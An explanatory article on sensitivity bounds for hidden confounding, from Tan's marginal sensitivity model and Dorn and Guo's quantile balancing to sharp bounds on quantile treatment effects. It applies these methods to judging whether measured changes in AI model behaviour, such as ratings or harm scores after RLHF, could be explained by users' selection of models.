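# Using sensitivity bounds on quantile treatment effects to test whether a measured change in AI behaviour could be due to hidden confounding

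## What does it mean for a measured change in AI behaviour to be confounded?

Sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding is a statistical way to work out how much of a difference between two groups an unrecorded factor could have produced. Epidemiologists and economists developed it for studies in which nobody assigned people to groups at random, such as when patients and doctors chose the treatment or workers decided whether to join a training programme. Evidence about AI systems often has the same form. A developer releases a new model, users decide when to use it, and its answers receive better ratings than the old model's. The difference may come from the model or from the requests that people brought to it. Statisticians call the comparison confounded if some factor influenced both which model answered and how good the result was.

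### An example with counts

In a made-up example, a company offers an old and a new assistant side by side for a month. Users pick one for each request and mark the answer good or bad. Each assistant handles 1,000 requests. The new one gets 820 good marks and the old one 670, an apparent improvement of 15 percentage points. An analyst then sorts the requests by difficulty.

| Requests | Assistant | Number | Good marks | Share good |
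|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | New | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| Easy | Old | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Hard | New | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Hard | Old | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| All | New | 1,000 | 820 | 82% |
| All | Old | 1,000 | 670 | 67% |

The new assistant does 5 points worse on easy requests and 10 points worse on hard ones. It leads overall because 80% of its requests were easy, compared with 20% of the old assistant's. Selection can also create a gap between two equally good assistants. If both had succeeded on 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, the same split of requests would have given the new assistant an overall success rate of 82% and the old one 58%, a 24-point lead.

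Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a real example from a 1986 comparison of two kidney-stone treatments. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a small puncture in 83%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% to 87%) and large ones (73% to 69%). Doctors had used surgery for 77% of the large stones, which are harder to treat, but for only 24% of the small ones.

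In the standard vocabulary of causal inference, each request in the assistant example is a unit, the treatment is the assistant that answered it, and the outcome is the mark, 1 for good and 0 for bad. Each request has two potential outcomes: Y1, the mark it would get from the new assistant, and Y0, the mark it would get from the old one. The effect on a single request is Y1 − Y0. We can't calculate this effect from the log, because each request went to only one assistant and its other potential outcome is missing.

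Difficulty is a confounder here because it affects both the choice of assistant and the mark. The propensity score p is the probability that a request with given recorded characteristics goes to the new assistant, which is 0.8 for easy requests and 0.2 for hard ones. Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, among requests with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of assistant is unrelated to Y1 and Y0. If it holds once difficulty is known, the analyst can correct the comparison by weighting each mark by 1/p for the new assistant and 1/(1 − p) for the old. The new assistant's good marks become 720/0.8 + 100/0.2 = 1,400 out of 2,000 requests, or 70%. The old assistant's become 190/0.2 + 480/0.8 = 1,550, or 77.5%. The average effect of the new assistant is therefore −7.5 points, midway between −5 for easy requests and −10 for hard ones because half of all requests were easy. The overall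 effect is always a weighted average of the effects within the groups, so if the effect is negative in every group it is also negative overall, whereas a raw difference can change sign when the groups are pooled.

All of this depends on unconfoundedness, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls fundamentally untestable, because it concerns marks that nobody saw. For example, people who write careful prompts might prefer the new assistant and also get better answers from any assistant. The table would then look the same, but the −7.5 would also be wrong.

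### Selection in records of AI use

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five AI coding agents. Maintainers merged 53.8% of those that listed a co-author, usually a human, and 79.8% of the rest. But for most of the agents taken separately, co-authored pull requests had the higher merge rate, by 41.2 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 33.5 for Cognition's Devin. The pooled gap arose because OpenAI's Codex supplied 64.9% of the pull requests, had a high merge rate and seldom listed a co-author.

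The treatment in that study is co-authorship, not a choice between two models, but the results are relevant to any comparison of this kind. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repository, the 33.5-point difference for Devin shrank to 1.6 points. Among pull requests with more than one commit, Copilot's advantage fell to 4.8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although only 38 pull requests without a co-author remained in that comparison and a moderate effect is still possible. Stratifying by agent, which had seemed to resolve the paradox, was therefore not enough, and the Devin difference could be corrected only because the data included repository names.

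Comparisons between agents can be confounded in a related way if the agents work on different mixes of tasks. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that maintainers accepted 77.9% of Codex's pull requests and 61.6% of Devin's, but on testing tasks Devin led by 64.7% to 59.6%. Devin's lead did not meet the study's significance threshold, and Codex was well ahead on bug fixes (83.0% to 45.6%), so the mix of tasks probably does not explain the whole overall gap. Still, acceptance ranged from 55.4% for performance work to 84.0% for routine chores, so an uneven mix could easily distort a ranking.

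Users of chat assistants also choose models by task. Anthropic (2026) reported that paying users of Claude.ai chose Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. If users give harder tasks to the stronger model, the confounding runs in the opposite direction from the fictitious example, and raw ratings understate the stronger model's advantage. Hidden selection may therefore make a newer system look worse than it is.

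An analyst can record task type, but Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe factors that are harder to see. A reader who likes concise prose may pick the model known for it and also rate its summaries more favourably. A programmer's familiarity with a code base may affect both which assistant they open and whether the resulting patch works. Assigning models at random breaks the link between these factors and the choice of model, but Jin and Syrgkanis note that such experiments disrupt users and tend to stay small.

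### RLHF, averages and quantiles

Many reported improvements in AI behaviour come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people have rated or preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which predicts how much people would like any given answer. They then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The feedback is noisy and differs between annotators. A claim that RLHF improved a model is a claim about a treatment, where the old model is the version before RLHF and the new model is the version after.

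This training raises an average, the expected reward over prompts and answers, and developers often report averages too. An average can improve while the behaviour that people worry about gets worse. Suppose we could see both potential outcomes for each of five requests, scored for severity of harm from 0 (none) to 10.

| Request | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model (Y0) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
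| New model (Y1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Difference (Y1 − Y0) | −1 | −2 | −1 | −3 | +6 | −0.2 |

The new model is slightly less harmful on average but produces the only disaster. Comparing quantiles shows both the typical improvement and the worse extreme. The median, or 50% quantile, is the middle score when the scores are in order. The 90% quantile is the lowest score with at least 90% of the scores at or below it, which with five scores is the highest one. A quantile treatment effect is a quantile of the Y1 distribution minus the same quantile of the Y0 distribution. In order, the new model's scores are 0, 1, 1, 2, 10 and the old model's are 2, 3, 3, 3, 4. The effect at the median is 1 − 3 = −2, an improvement, and the effect at the 90% quantile is 10 − 4 = +6. *Causal Inference for Quantile Treatment Effects* (2021) describes the effect at each quantile as the horizontal distance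 between the two cumulative distribution curves. Quantile effects are also useful when the rare outcomes are good. A model that fails at most attempts on a hard problem but occasionally solves it may have an unimpressive mean and a very valuable upper quantile.

A quantile treatment effect compares two distributions and does not follow individual requests. In the table, the median of the five differences is −1, while the quantile treatment effect at the median is −2. The two calculations always agree for means but generally don't for quantiles. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that they coincide if the treatment leaves the ranking of units unchanged, so that the request with the worst score under one model also has the worst score under the other. It also argues that someone who must choose one treatment for everybody needs only the two separate distributions. This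 applies to a company deciding whether to replace the old model for all users, but not to a user who wants to know whether request E will go badly.

Hidden selection can distort a quantile as well as a mean. For example, if users keep their riskiest requests away from the new model, its log may never contain them. Estimating effects on quantiles also requires a stronger assumption than estimating an average effect. For an average effect, the two groups of requests need only have equal mean potential outcomes once the analyst has accounted for recorded characteristics, whereas for quantiles the whole distributions of potential outcomes have to match.

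### When nobody recorded the difficulty

If the company with the two assistants had never recorded difficulty, its log would contain only 820 good and 180 bad marks for the new assistant, and 670 good and 330 bad for the old one. Nobody knows how the new assistant would have done on the old one's 1,000 requests, or the old assistant on the new one's. Without any assumptions, either could have succeeded on anywhere from zero to all 1,000 of the other's requests. Over all 2,000 requests, the new assistant's success rate could then be anywhere from 41% to 91% and the old assistant's from 33.5% to 83.5%, so the effect lies between −42.5 and +57.5 percentage points.

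Reporting such a range, instead of a single number that the data cannot support, is called partial identification. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes the aim as finding every value of the quantity of interest that is consistent with the observed data and the stated assumptions. Bounds that contain exactly those values are called sharp. Looser bounds are still valid and often easier to compute, but they include values that the data and assumptions rule out.

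The 100-point range above is sharp but nearly useless, and narrowing it requires a further assumption. One option, formalised as the marginal sensitivity model, is to assume that no unrecorded factor changes the odds of choosing the new assistant by more than a certain multiple. These odds were 1 to 1 overall, so if an unrecorded factor can multiply or divide them by at most 1.5, p stays between 0.4 and 0.6 however difficult the request is.

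By Bayes' rule, the same multiple limits how much the two groups of requests can differ in their potential outcomes. The new assistant failed on 18% of its own requests, so it would have failed on between 12% and 27% of the old assistant's. Averaging the two groups puts its overall success rate between 77.5% and 85%. The old assistant failed on 33% of its own requests and would have failed on between 22% and 49.5% of the new one's, so its overall success rate is between 58.75% and 72.5%. Subtracting the old assistant's highest rate from the new one's lowest gives an effect of +5 points, and subtracting the old assistant's lowest rate from the new one's highest gives about +26. This range is also sharp, since *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) shows that a single hidden factor can push both averages to their opposite extremes at once.

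On that assumption, hidden selection could explain part of the 15-point improvement but not all of it. In this example, though, the true effect was a decline of 7.5 points, well outside the range. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumed limit was too strict, because difficulty had moved the odds to 4 to 1 for easy requests and 1 to 4 for hard ones, a factor of 4. Allowing for a factor of 4 widens the range to between −24 and +47 points, which includes the true effect but does not show whether it is positive or negative. The economist Charles Manski observed that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, and *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) takes this general trade-off as its starting point.

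Nobody can determine the right limit on hidden confounding from a log without difficulty labels, so it often helps to start from the conclusion and work out how strong the confounding would have to be to overturn it. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) traces this approach to a 1959 analysis of smoking and lung cancer by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues, which found that an unmeasured factor would have to be implausibly strong to overturn the causal reading. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, likewise describe sensitivity analysis as accepting that unmeasured factors exist and working out how strong they would need to be.

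For a reported improvement in an AI system, we can ask how strong hidden selection would have to be to account for it. The answer means little if there was no selection, for example because an experimenter assigned the models at random or ran both on every prompt, so we also have to ask whether hidden selection occurred at all.

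## How does the marginal sensitivity model limit hidden confounding?

The limit of 1.5 on the odds in the example of the two assistants was an instance of the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. It relates the propensity score p, which an analyst can estimate from the log, to a second probability, q. This is the chance that a request goes to the new model given its recorded characteristics and the hidden factors as well. Nobody can estimate q, but Tan's assumption keeps its odds within a factor Λ of the odds implied by p:

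1/Λ ≤ [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)] ≤ Λ

This has to hold for every request. If Λ is 1, then q equals p and there is no hidden confounding. If Λ is very large, q can be almost anything. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* explains that the word "marginal" refers to p, which averages (or marginalises) over the hidden factors.

Suppose Λ = 2, so that hidden factors can at most double or halve the odds. If p is 0.5, the odds are 1 to 1, so the true odds lie between 0.5 and 2 and q lies between 1/3 and 2/3. If p is 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1, so the true odds lie between 4.5 and 18 and q lies between 0.82 and 0.95. The same Λ allows a much smaller change in probability when p is close to 0 or 1.

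| p | Range of q at Λ = 2 | Range of q at Λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 to 0.95 | 0.69 to 0.97 |

The assumption doesn't require an analyst to say how many hidden factors there are or how they influence the choice of model, as Dorn and Guo (2021) point out in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*. Λ also doesn't limit how strongly the hidden factors affect the outcome, so they could predict it perfectly. Tan (2022) proved in *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* that treating Y1 itself as the hidden factor gives the same bounds on the average of Y1. We can then read q as the probability that a request goes to the new model given the score it would get there.

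### From odds to weights

Weighting the new model's outcomes by 1/p corrects only for the recorded characteristics. To correct for the hidden factors too, we would need the weight 1/q, which equals 1 + (1 − q)/q. The 1 represents the request itself, whose outcome is in the log, and (1 − q)/q represents similar requests that went to the old model. Only the second term is uncertain. Under Tan's assumption, it lies between (1 − p)/(Λp) and Λ(1 − p)/p.

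With Λ = 2 and p = 0.5, an outcome that ordinarily counts for 2 requests can count for between 1.5 and 3. With the same Λ and p = 0.9, an outcome from the new model ordinarily counts for 1.11 requests and can count for between 1.06 and 1.22, so hidden selection hardly matters for Y1. It matters a great deal for Y0, because each outcome from the old model ordinarily counts for 10 requests and can count for between 5.5 and 19.

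Tan restates the assumption in terms of outcomes. Among requests with the same recorded characteristics, some share of those sent to the new model got a given score, and some share of those sent to the old model would have got that score from the new one. By Bayes' rule, the second share divided by the first equals the odds implied by p divided by the odds implied by q, so this ratio also lies between 1/Λ and Λ. Weighting the new model's observed scores by this ratio gives the scores it would have got on the old model's requests. The weights must average 1 over the new model's requests, because the reweighted shares have to add up to 100%.

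### Why the worst case has two weights

Suppose the new model's answers to some group of similar requests got severity scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 equally often, for a mean of 3.5. To find the highest mean the new model could have had on the old model's requests if Λ = 2, we choose a weight for each score. Each weight must lie between ½ and 2, and the six must average 1.

| Severity score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Weighted mean |
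|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for the highest mean | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 2 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Weights for the lowest mean | 2 | 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 2.0 |

No other choice of weights gives a mean higher than 5.5. If some score had a weight above the minimum while a higher score had a weight below the maximum, we could raise the mean by moving a little weight from the lower score to the higher one. We can keep doing this until every score above some threshold has weight Λ and every score below it has weight 1/Λ.

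The threshold follows from the requirement that the weights average 1. If a share s of the scores lies above it, then sΛ + (1 − s)/Λ = 1, which gives s = 1/(1 + Λ). The threshold is therefore the Λ/(1 + Λ) quantile, or the two-thirds quantile at Λ = 2 and the 80% quantile at Λ = 4. For the lowest mean, the large weight instead goes to scores below the 1/(1 + Λ) quantile. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* writes the result using conditional value at risk, a finance term for the average of the outcomes beyond a given quantile. The worst case is a weighted average of the overall mean, with weight 1/Λ, and this tail average, with weight 1 − 1/Λ. In the example, the top third of the scores averages 7.5, so the worst case is half of 3.5 plus half of 7.5, which is again 5.5.

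We combine the scores in the log with these extremes to bound the mean of Y1 over all requests. If p = 0.5, the mean lies between 2.75 and 4.5. If p = 0.9, only a tenth of the scores are missing, and the mean lies between 3.35 and 3.7.

The bounds for good and bad marks follow the same rule. At Λ = 1.5, the threshold leaves 40% of the outcomes on the bad side. Only 18% of the new assistant's marks were bad, so all of them got the full weight, which gives the earlier figure of 27%. At Λ = 4, the threshold leaves 20% on the bad side. Multiplying the old assistant's 33% failure rate by 4 would give an impossible 132%, but the constraint on the average limits the rate to about 83%.

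In the worst case, users steer requests away from the new model exactly when it would do badly on them. If p = 0.5 and Λ = 2, requests with a score above the threshold have a one-third chance of going to the new model, and all others have a two-thirds chance. This sudden jump is not very realistic. Analysts can instead require similar outcomes to have similar weights. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) describes this as an extension. The requirement can only narrow the range, but the analyst has to choose a second number that can't be estimated from the data, and the simple solution with two weights no longer applies.

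### Why the earlier bounds on averages are too wide

Tan's 2006 paper showed how to calculate bounds by linear programming but did not account for sampling error. Zhao and colleagues supplied a practical method that does. They add up the new model's weighted outcomes, divide by the total weight, and find the highest and lowest results possible as every weight varies within its limits. The extreme weights again have two levels, so a computer only has to try each observed outcome as the threshold. To allow for sampling error, they draw many random resamples of the log, repeat the calculation on each, and take a low percentile of the lower bounds and a high percentile of the upper bounds. Analysts usually estimate p with a fitted formula such as a logistic regression, in which case Λ has to cover errors in the formula as well as hidden factors.

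This method gives valid bounds in large samples, but it doesn't use all the information in the log. In a made-up case, users send 200 easy and 200 hard requests, the log records which are which, and half of each kind go to the new model. The new model scores 10 on every easy request and 0 on every hard one. If difficulty predicts the score perfectly, hidden factors can't bias the estimate, so the mean of Y1 over all 400 requests must be 5 whatever Λ is.

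The earlier method still gives a range at Λ = 2. It allows a weight of 3 for each easy request and 1.5 for each hard one, which makes the average 6.67. It also allows the reverse, which makes the average 3.33. But the first set of weights implies 300 easy requests and 150 hard ones. The log contains 200 of each, so those weights can't be right.

Dorn and Guo make the same point with a hidden-factor probability of 1/3 for units with a negative value of a recorded characteristic and 2/3 for the rest. This satisfies Tan's odds limit at p = 0.5. But if it were true, two-thirds of the units with non-negative values would have received the treatment, and in the data only half did. The correct weights must reproduce the average of every quantity we can compute from the recorded characteristics, such as the share of easy requests, the average prompt length or the average squared prompt length. If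 any characteristic is continuous, there are infinitely many of these balancing constraints. Tan identified them in 2006 but considered it intractable to impose them all.

### One constraint on a quantile

Dorn and Guo proved that a single constraint is enough for each bound. For the upper bound on the mean of Y1, the weights only have to balance Q, the conditional quantile of the outcome at level Λ/(1 + Λ) among the new model's requests with given recorded characteristics.

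The proof splits each outcome Y into Q and the remainder, Y − Q. Since Q depends only on recorded characteristics, the balancing constraint fixes its weighted average. The weighted average of the remainder is highest when every outcome above Q has the largest permitted weight and every outcome below Q has the smallest. These are the two-level weights from before, but with a separate threshold for each combination of characteristics. At every such combination, a share 1/(1 + Λ) of the outcomes lies above Q, which is the share needed for the weights to have the correct average. (If many outcomes exactly equal Q, an intermediate weight for them keeps the average correct.) The maximising weights under the single constraint therefore already satisfy all the others, so adding those constraints can't narrow the bound. The lower bound works the same way with the 1/(1 + Λ) quantile.

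The quantile level depends only on Λ, which makes estimation easier. Under other sensitivity assumptions, the level often varies with the recorded characteristics, and an analyst may then have to estimate a range of quantiles. The result also implies that the earlier method is sharp only if the recorded characteristics do not affect these quantiles. Dorn and Guo consider this so unusual that they think the earlier method can be improved on in nearly every application.

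The paper uses an example with normal distributions to show how large the gap can be. A recorded characteristic X has mean 0 and variance σ². A coin flip decides the treatment, so p = 1/2, and the outcome is normal with mean X and variance 1. With Λ = 2, the sharp range for the mean of Y1 is ±0.27. This follows from the two-level rule. At any value of X, the top third of outcomes lies on average 1.09 above X, so in the untreated group Y1 could on average exceed X by half of that, or about 0.55. The untreated group is half of the population, so the overall mean could shift by up to 0.27.

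The earlier method doesn't use X in this way. It applies the reweighting to the full spread of the outcomes, which has a standard deviation of √(σ² + 1), so in large samples its range is at least ±0.27√(σ² + 1). This lower bound is ±0.39 when σ is 1 and ±0.86, more than three times the sharp range, when σ is 3. The sharp range stays at ±0.27 however large σ is, so the excess grows without limit as σ increases.

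For the average effect, the margins for Y1 and Y0 add up. If outcomes are normal given the recorded characteristics, with the same spread under both treatments, Dorn and Guo's sharp range is the usual estimate plus or minus

[(Λ² − 1)/Λ] × φ × (average standard deviation)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at its Λ/(1 + Λ) quantile, and the standard deviation is that of the outcomes around their predicted values. At Λ = 2 the margin is about 0.55 standard deviations, and at Λ = 3 about 0.85. The propensity score drops out of the formula, because when more requests go to the new model the uncertainty about Y1 falls by as much as the uncertainty about Y0 rises.

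Better prediction from recorded characteristics therefore makes a finding more robust, even though it does not change Λ. Tan's 2022 paper proves this more generally. The distance from the ordinary estimate of the mean of Y1 to each bound is (Λ − 1/Λ) times a weighted average error of a quantile regression, a method that predicts a quantile from recorded characteristics. If a company records task type, prompt length and language, and these predict ratings well, hidden selection can change the comparison less. If a range includes zero at a small Λ, the finding may look fragile only because the analyst used bounds that were not sharp.

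### The quantile balancing procedure

Dorn and Guo's method for real data is called quantile balancing. For the upper bound on the mean of Y1 it has four steps:

1. Estimate p for each request from its recorded characteristics.
2. Using only the new model's requests, estimate the Λ/(1 + Λ) quantile of the outcome given those characteristics.
3. Find the weights that make the weighted average outcome as high as possible. Each weight must stay within its limits, and both the total weight and the weighted sum of the estimated quantiles must equal what the ordinary weights 1/p would give.
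4. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the log to allow for sampling error.

The lower bound uses the 1/(1 + Λ) quantile. The analyst then does the same for the old model and subtracts one range from the other, as in the example of the two assistants. The optimisation problem in step 3 reduces to an ordinary quantile regression, which standard software can fit.

The estimated quantile may well be wrong, for example because the analyst fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, but in a large sample this error makes the bounds too wide, not too narrow. The true worst-case weights balance every function of the recorded characteristics, including a badly estimated quantile. They therefore remain among the candidates in step 3, give or take sampling error, and the maximum can't fall below the value they produce. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* proves a similar result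 for a wider class of problems. An error in p, however, can make the bounds too narrow.

The guarantee is weaker in small samples. Dorn and Guo ran 1,000 simulations with 500 observations each and intervals meant to cover the whole sharp range 90% of the time. When the true relationship was linear, the intervals based on linear quantile regression covered the range in only about 85.4% of runs. Those based on random forests covered it in 95.5%, and those from the earlier method covered it in all runs. Zhao and colleagues also found too little coverage in some simulations with 200 observations and some values of p close to zero, and the problem grew worse as the permitted confounding increased. A log from a large service has far more than 500 requests, but an analyst who studies a rare task or harm may have a sample as small as those in the simulations.

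The statistical guarantees for quantile balancing also require continuous outcomes, but many AI logs record discrete ones, such as thumbs-up marks or ratings from 1 to 5. The formulas for the sharp bounds still hold for these outcomes. Dorn and Guo expected a modified procedure to work for them, but did not prove it.

The extra precision can change a conclusion. Dorn and Guo examined union membership and wages among 668 American craftsmen and labourers in 1978. After weighting for recorded characteristics, union members earned about 26% more (0.23 on the logarithmic scale). Economists have long suspected that skill, which the survey captured only in part, raised both wages and the chance of getting a union job. At Λ = 2, the 90% interval from quantile balancing still excluded zero, while the earlier method's interval included it. The two ranges differed only slightly because the recorded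 characteristics did not predict wages especially well.

### Rosenbaum's model

The marginal sensitivity model adapts one that the statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed in the 1980s for studies with matched pairs. Each pair contains one treated and one untreated unit with the same recorded characteristics. Without hidden confounding, either unit was equally likely to be the treated one. Rosenbaum assumed that hidden differences between the two units change the odds of treatment by at most a factor Γ (gamma), so with Γ = 2, each unit's chance of being the treated one lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The analyst then tests the hypothesis that the treatment had no effect on any unit, and calculates the largest p-value that hidden differences within this limit could produce.

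Γ compares two units with each other, whereas Λ compares one unit with the average for its recorded characteristics, so the same number means different things in the two models. When the log of the two assistants left out difficulty, the correct Λ was 4, but Γ was 16 because the odds of choosing the new assistant were 16 times as high for an easy request as for a hard one. Zhao and colleagues show that any hidden factor within a limit of Λ is also within a limit of Γ = Λ², and that any hidden factor that satisfies Rosenbaum's limit and is consistent with the data also satisfies Tan's with Λ = Γ. A result that survives Γ = 3 is therefore not necessarily more robust than one that survives Λ = 2, since Λ = 2 can correspond to a Γ of up to 4.

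Zhao and colleagues consider Rosenbaum's model the natural choice for matched designs and Tan's for weighting. Confidence intervals under Rosenbaum's model also usually require the effect to be the same for every unit. That assumption would be hard to defend when comparing two AI models, because one may be better at code and worse at medical questions. Weighting under Tan's model doesn't require it.

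### Limits on the difference in probability

Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Identification of Treatment Effects under Conditional Partial Independence*, assume conditional c-dependence, which means that the probability of treatment given the recorded characteristics and one potential outcome differs from p by at most c. If c is 0, there is no hidden confounding. If c is at least as large as both p and 1 − p, the assumption has no effect, and the bounds are the very wide ones we would get with no assumption about selection.

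We can choose c so that the two models agree at p = 0.5, but they then disagree everywhere else:

| p | Range of q at Λ = 2 | Range of q at c = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.18 | 0 to 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 to 0.33 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 to 0.95 | 0.73 to 1 |

At p = 0.1, c-dependence allows some requests to have no chance of going to the new model. The log would contain no outcomes for those requests, and the permitted weight on the logged outcomes has no upper limit. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* shows that this happens whenever p is no larger than c. The upper bound on the mean of Y1 then depends on the highest possible score and is infinite if the scale has no maximum. The worst-case threshold also changes with p. With c = 1/6, it is the two-thirds quantile at p = 0.5 and roughly the 92% quantile at p = 0.2. Under Tan's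 model with Λ = 2, it is the two-thirds quantile at every p.

Neither assumption is better in every case. A change in probability is easier to explain than a change in odds, and c-dependence can allow for a hidden routing rule that never sends certain requests to the new model. No finite Λ allows for such a rule if the rest of the group has some chance of going there. But a single c for all requests is a loose limit where p is small and a strict one where p is near 0.5, so the loose limit may largely determine the result if most users rarely choose the new model.

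If an analyst reports results under both assumptions, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the assumptions are closely related. Masten, Poirier and Ren (2025), in *A General Approach to Relaxing Unconfoundedness*, show that both are special cases of one general assumption, which sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of treatment for each combination of recorded characteristics. They warn that mathematically related analyses are not necessarily independent checks. They also derive sharp bounds on quantile effects under the general assumption, which earlier work on Tan's model had not provided.

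## What are the sharp bounds on quantile and distributional effects?

The reweighting of the log that gives the worst case for an average also gives the worst case for every quantile. Masten and colleagues reach this result by bounding the whole distribution function of Y1, which gives, for each score y, the share of requests on which the new model would score y or less. Reading the same curve in reverse, from a share to a score, gives a quantile.

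### Bounds on the distribution function

In a group of requests with the same recorded characteristics, a share p went to the new model. Among these, F(y) is the share whose answers scored y or less. We want F₁(y), the share of answers that would score y or less if the new model had answered every request in the group.

Under Tan's model, any given score is between 1/Λ and Λ times as common among the old model's requests as among the new model's. The new model's own requests make up a share p of the group and need no correction. The share of any score in the whole group is therefore its share in the log multiplied by a number between

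a = p + (1 − p)/Λ  and  b = p + (1 − p)Λ

With p = 0.5 and Λ = 2, a is 0.75 and b is 1.5. If 10% of the new model's logged answers get a particular score, then between 7.5% and 15% of its answers to all requests could get that score.

The same limits apply to a whole range of scores. For scores of y or less, they put F₁(y) between aF(y) and bF(y). Scores above y have a share of 1 − F(y) in the log, so their true share lies between a(1 − F(y)) and b(1 − F(y)), and F₁(y) is 1 minus that. All of these limits hold at once, which gives

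max{aF(y), 1 − b(1 − F(y))} ≤ F₁(y) ≤ min{bF(y), 1 − a(1 − F(y))}

Each of the four branches describes an extreme form of hidden selection:

| Branch | Extreme case | Where it sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit, aF | Scores up to y are as rare as Λ permits | F(y) below Λ/(1 + Λ) |
| Lower limit, 1 − b(1 − F) | Scores above y are as common as Λ permits | F(y) above Λ/(1 + Λ) |
| Upper limit, bF | Scores up to y are as common as Λ permits | F(y) below 1/(1 + Λ) |
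| Upper limit, 1 − a(1 − F) | Scores above y are as rare as Λ permits | F(y) above 1/(1 + Λ) |

The lower and upper limits each need two formulas because shares must add up to 100%. If 90% of the logged scores lie above y, hidden selection can't make those scores 1.5 times as common, so the formula with b gives a negative lower limit, which is useless, and the formula with a applies instead. The switch between formulas is at the same threshold as in the two-level worst case for an average.

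For the six severity scores used earlier (0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, equally common in the log), p = 0.5 and Λ = 2 give these limits:

| Severity score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged share at or below | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Lowest possible share | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Highest possible share | 25% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |

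Each row of limits is a complete distribution. The lowest shares describe a model with a mean severity of 4.5 and the highest shares one with a mean of 2.75, which match the earlier bounds on the average. A single pattern of hidden selection can therefore make the new model as harmful as Λ permits at every level of severity at once. Masten and colleagues prove that the limits are sharp by constructing that pattern and checking that it reproduces the log. They also show that every fixed mixture of the two extreme distributions is possible, so any value between the limits is consistent with the data.

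For Y0, we take F from the old model's log and swap p and 1 − p.

The derivation also works if hidden factors can raise the odds by more than they can lower them, or if the limits depend on the recorded characteristics. But an analyst can't assume that hidden factors only raise the odds of choosing the new model. The true probabilities must average p within the group, so if none is below p, none can be above it. The bounds then reduce to the observed distribution, as they would without confounding.

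### From shares to quantiles

To bound the τ quantile of Y1, we find the scores at which the two limits reach τ. Solving the formulas for F shows that the true quantile lies between two quantiles of the new model's logged scores, at the levels

max{τ/b, 1 − (1 − τ)/a}  and  min{τ/a, 1 − (1 − τ)/b}

At p = 1/2, a equals (1 + Λ)/(2Λ) and b equals (1 + Λ)/2. Setting τ = 1/2 in either branch gives a lower level of 1/(1 + Λ) and an upper level of Λ/(1 + Λ). If Λ is 2, the median of Y1 lies between the one-third and two-thirds quantiles of the log. In the table above, these quantiles are scores of 1 and 3, and the logged median is 2.

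Higher quantiles have narrower ranges of levels. With p = 1/2:

| Quantile of Y1 | Λ = 1.5 | Λ = 2 | Λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% to 60% | 33.3% to 66.7% | 20% to 80% |
| 90% | 88% to 92% | 86.7% to 93.3% | 84% to 96% |
| 99% | 98.8% to 99.2% | 98.7% to 99.3% | 98.4% to 99.6% |

A narrow range of quantile levels can still correspond to a wide range of scores, because extreme scores are often far apart. The range of scores can also be hard to estimate, because in a log of 1,000 answers only about seven lie above the 99.3% quantile.

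When few logged answers score above some severity, the share above it over all requests is between a and b times the logged share. If 1% of the new model's logged answers are that severe, p is 0.5 and Λ is 2, the share over all requests is between 0.75% and 1.5%. Since b is never larger than Λ, hidden selection within the limit can't multiply a failure rate by more than Λ. If the true share in the log is zero, both bounds are zero, however large Λ is. Choosing a finite Λ therefore means assuming that every kind of failure the new model would produce turns up in its log at least occasionally, given enough data.

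As with averages, the range depends on p. If 90% of requests went to the new model and Λ is 2, the median of Y1 lies between the new model's logged 47% and 53% quantiles, while the median of Y0 can be anywhere between the old model's logged 26% and 74% quantiles. In a comparison made soon after a launch, when few people have switched, most of the uncertainty is in the new model's results instead.

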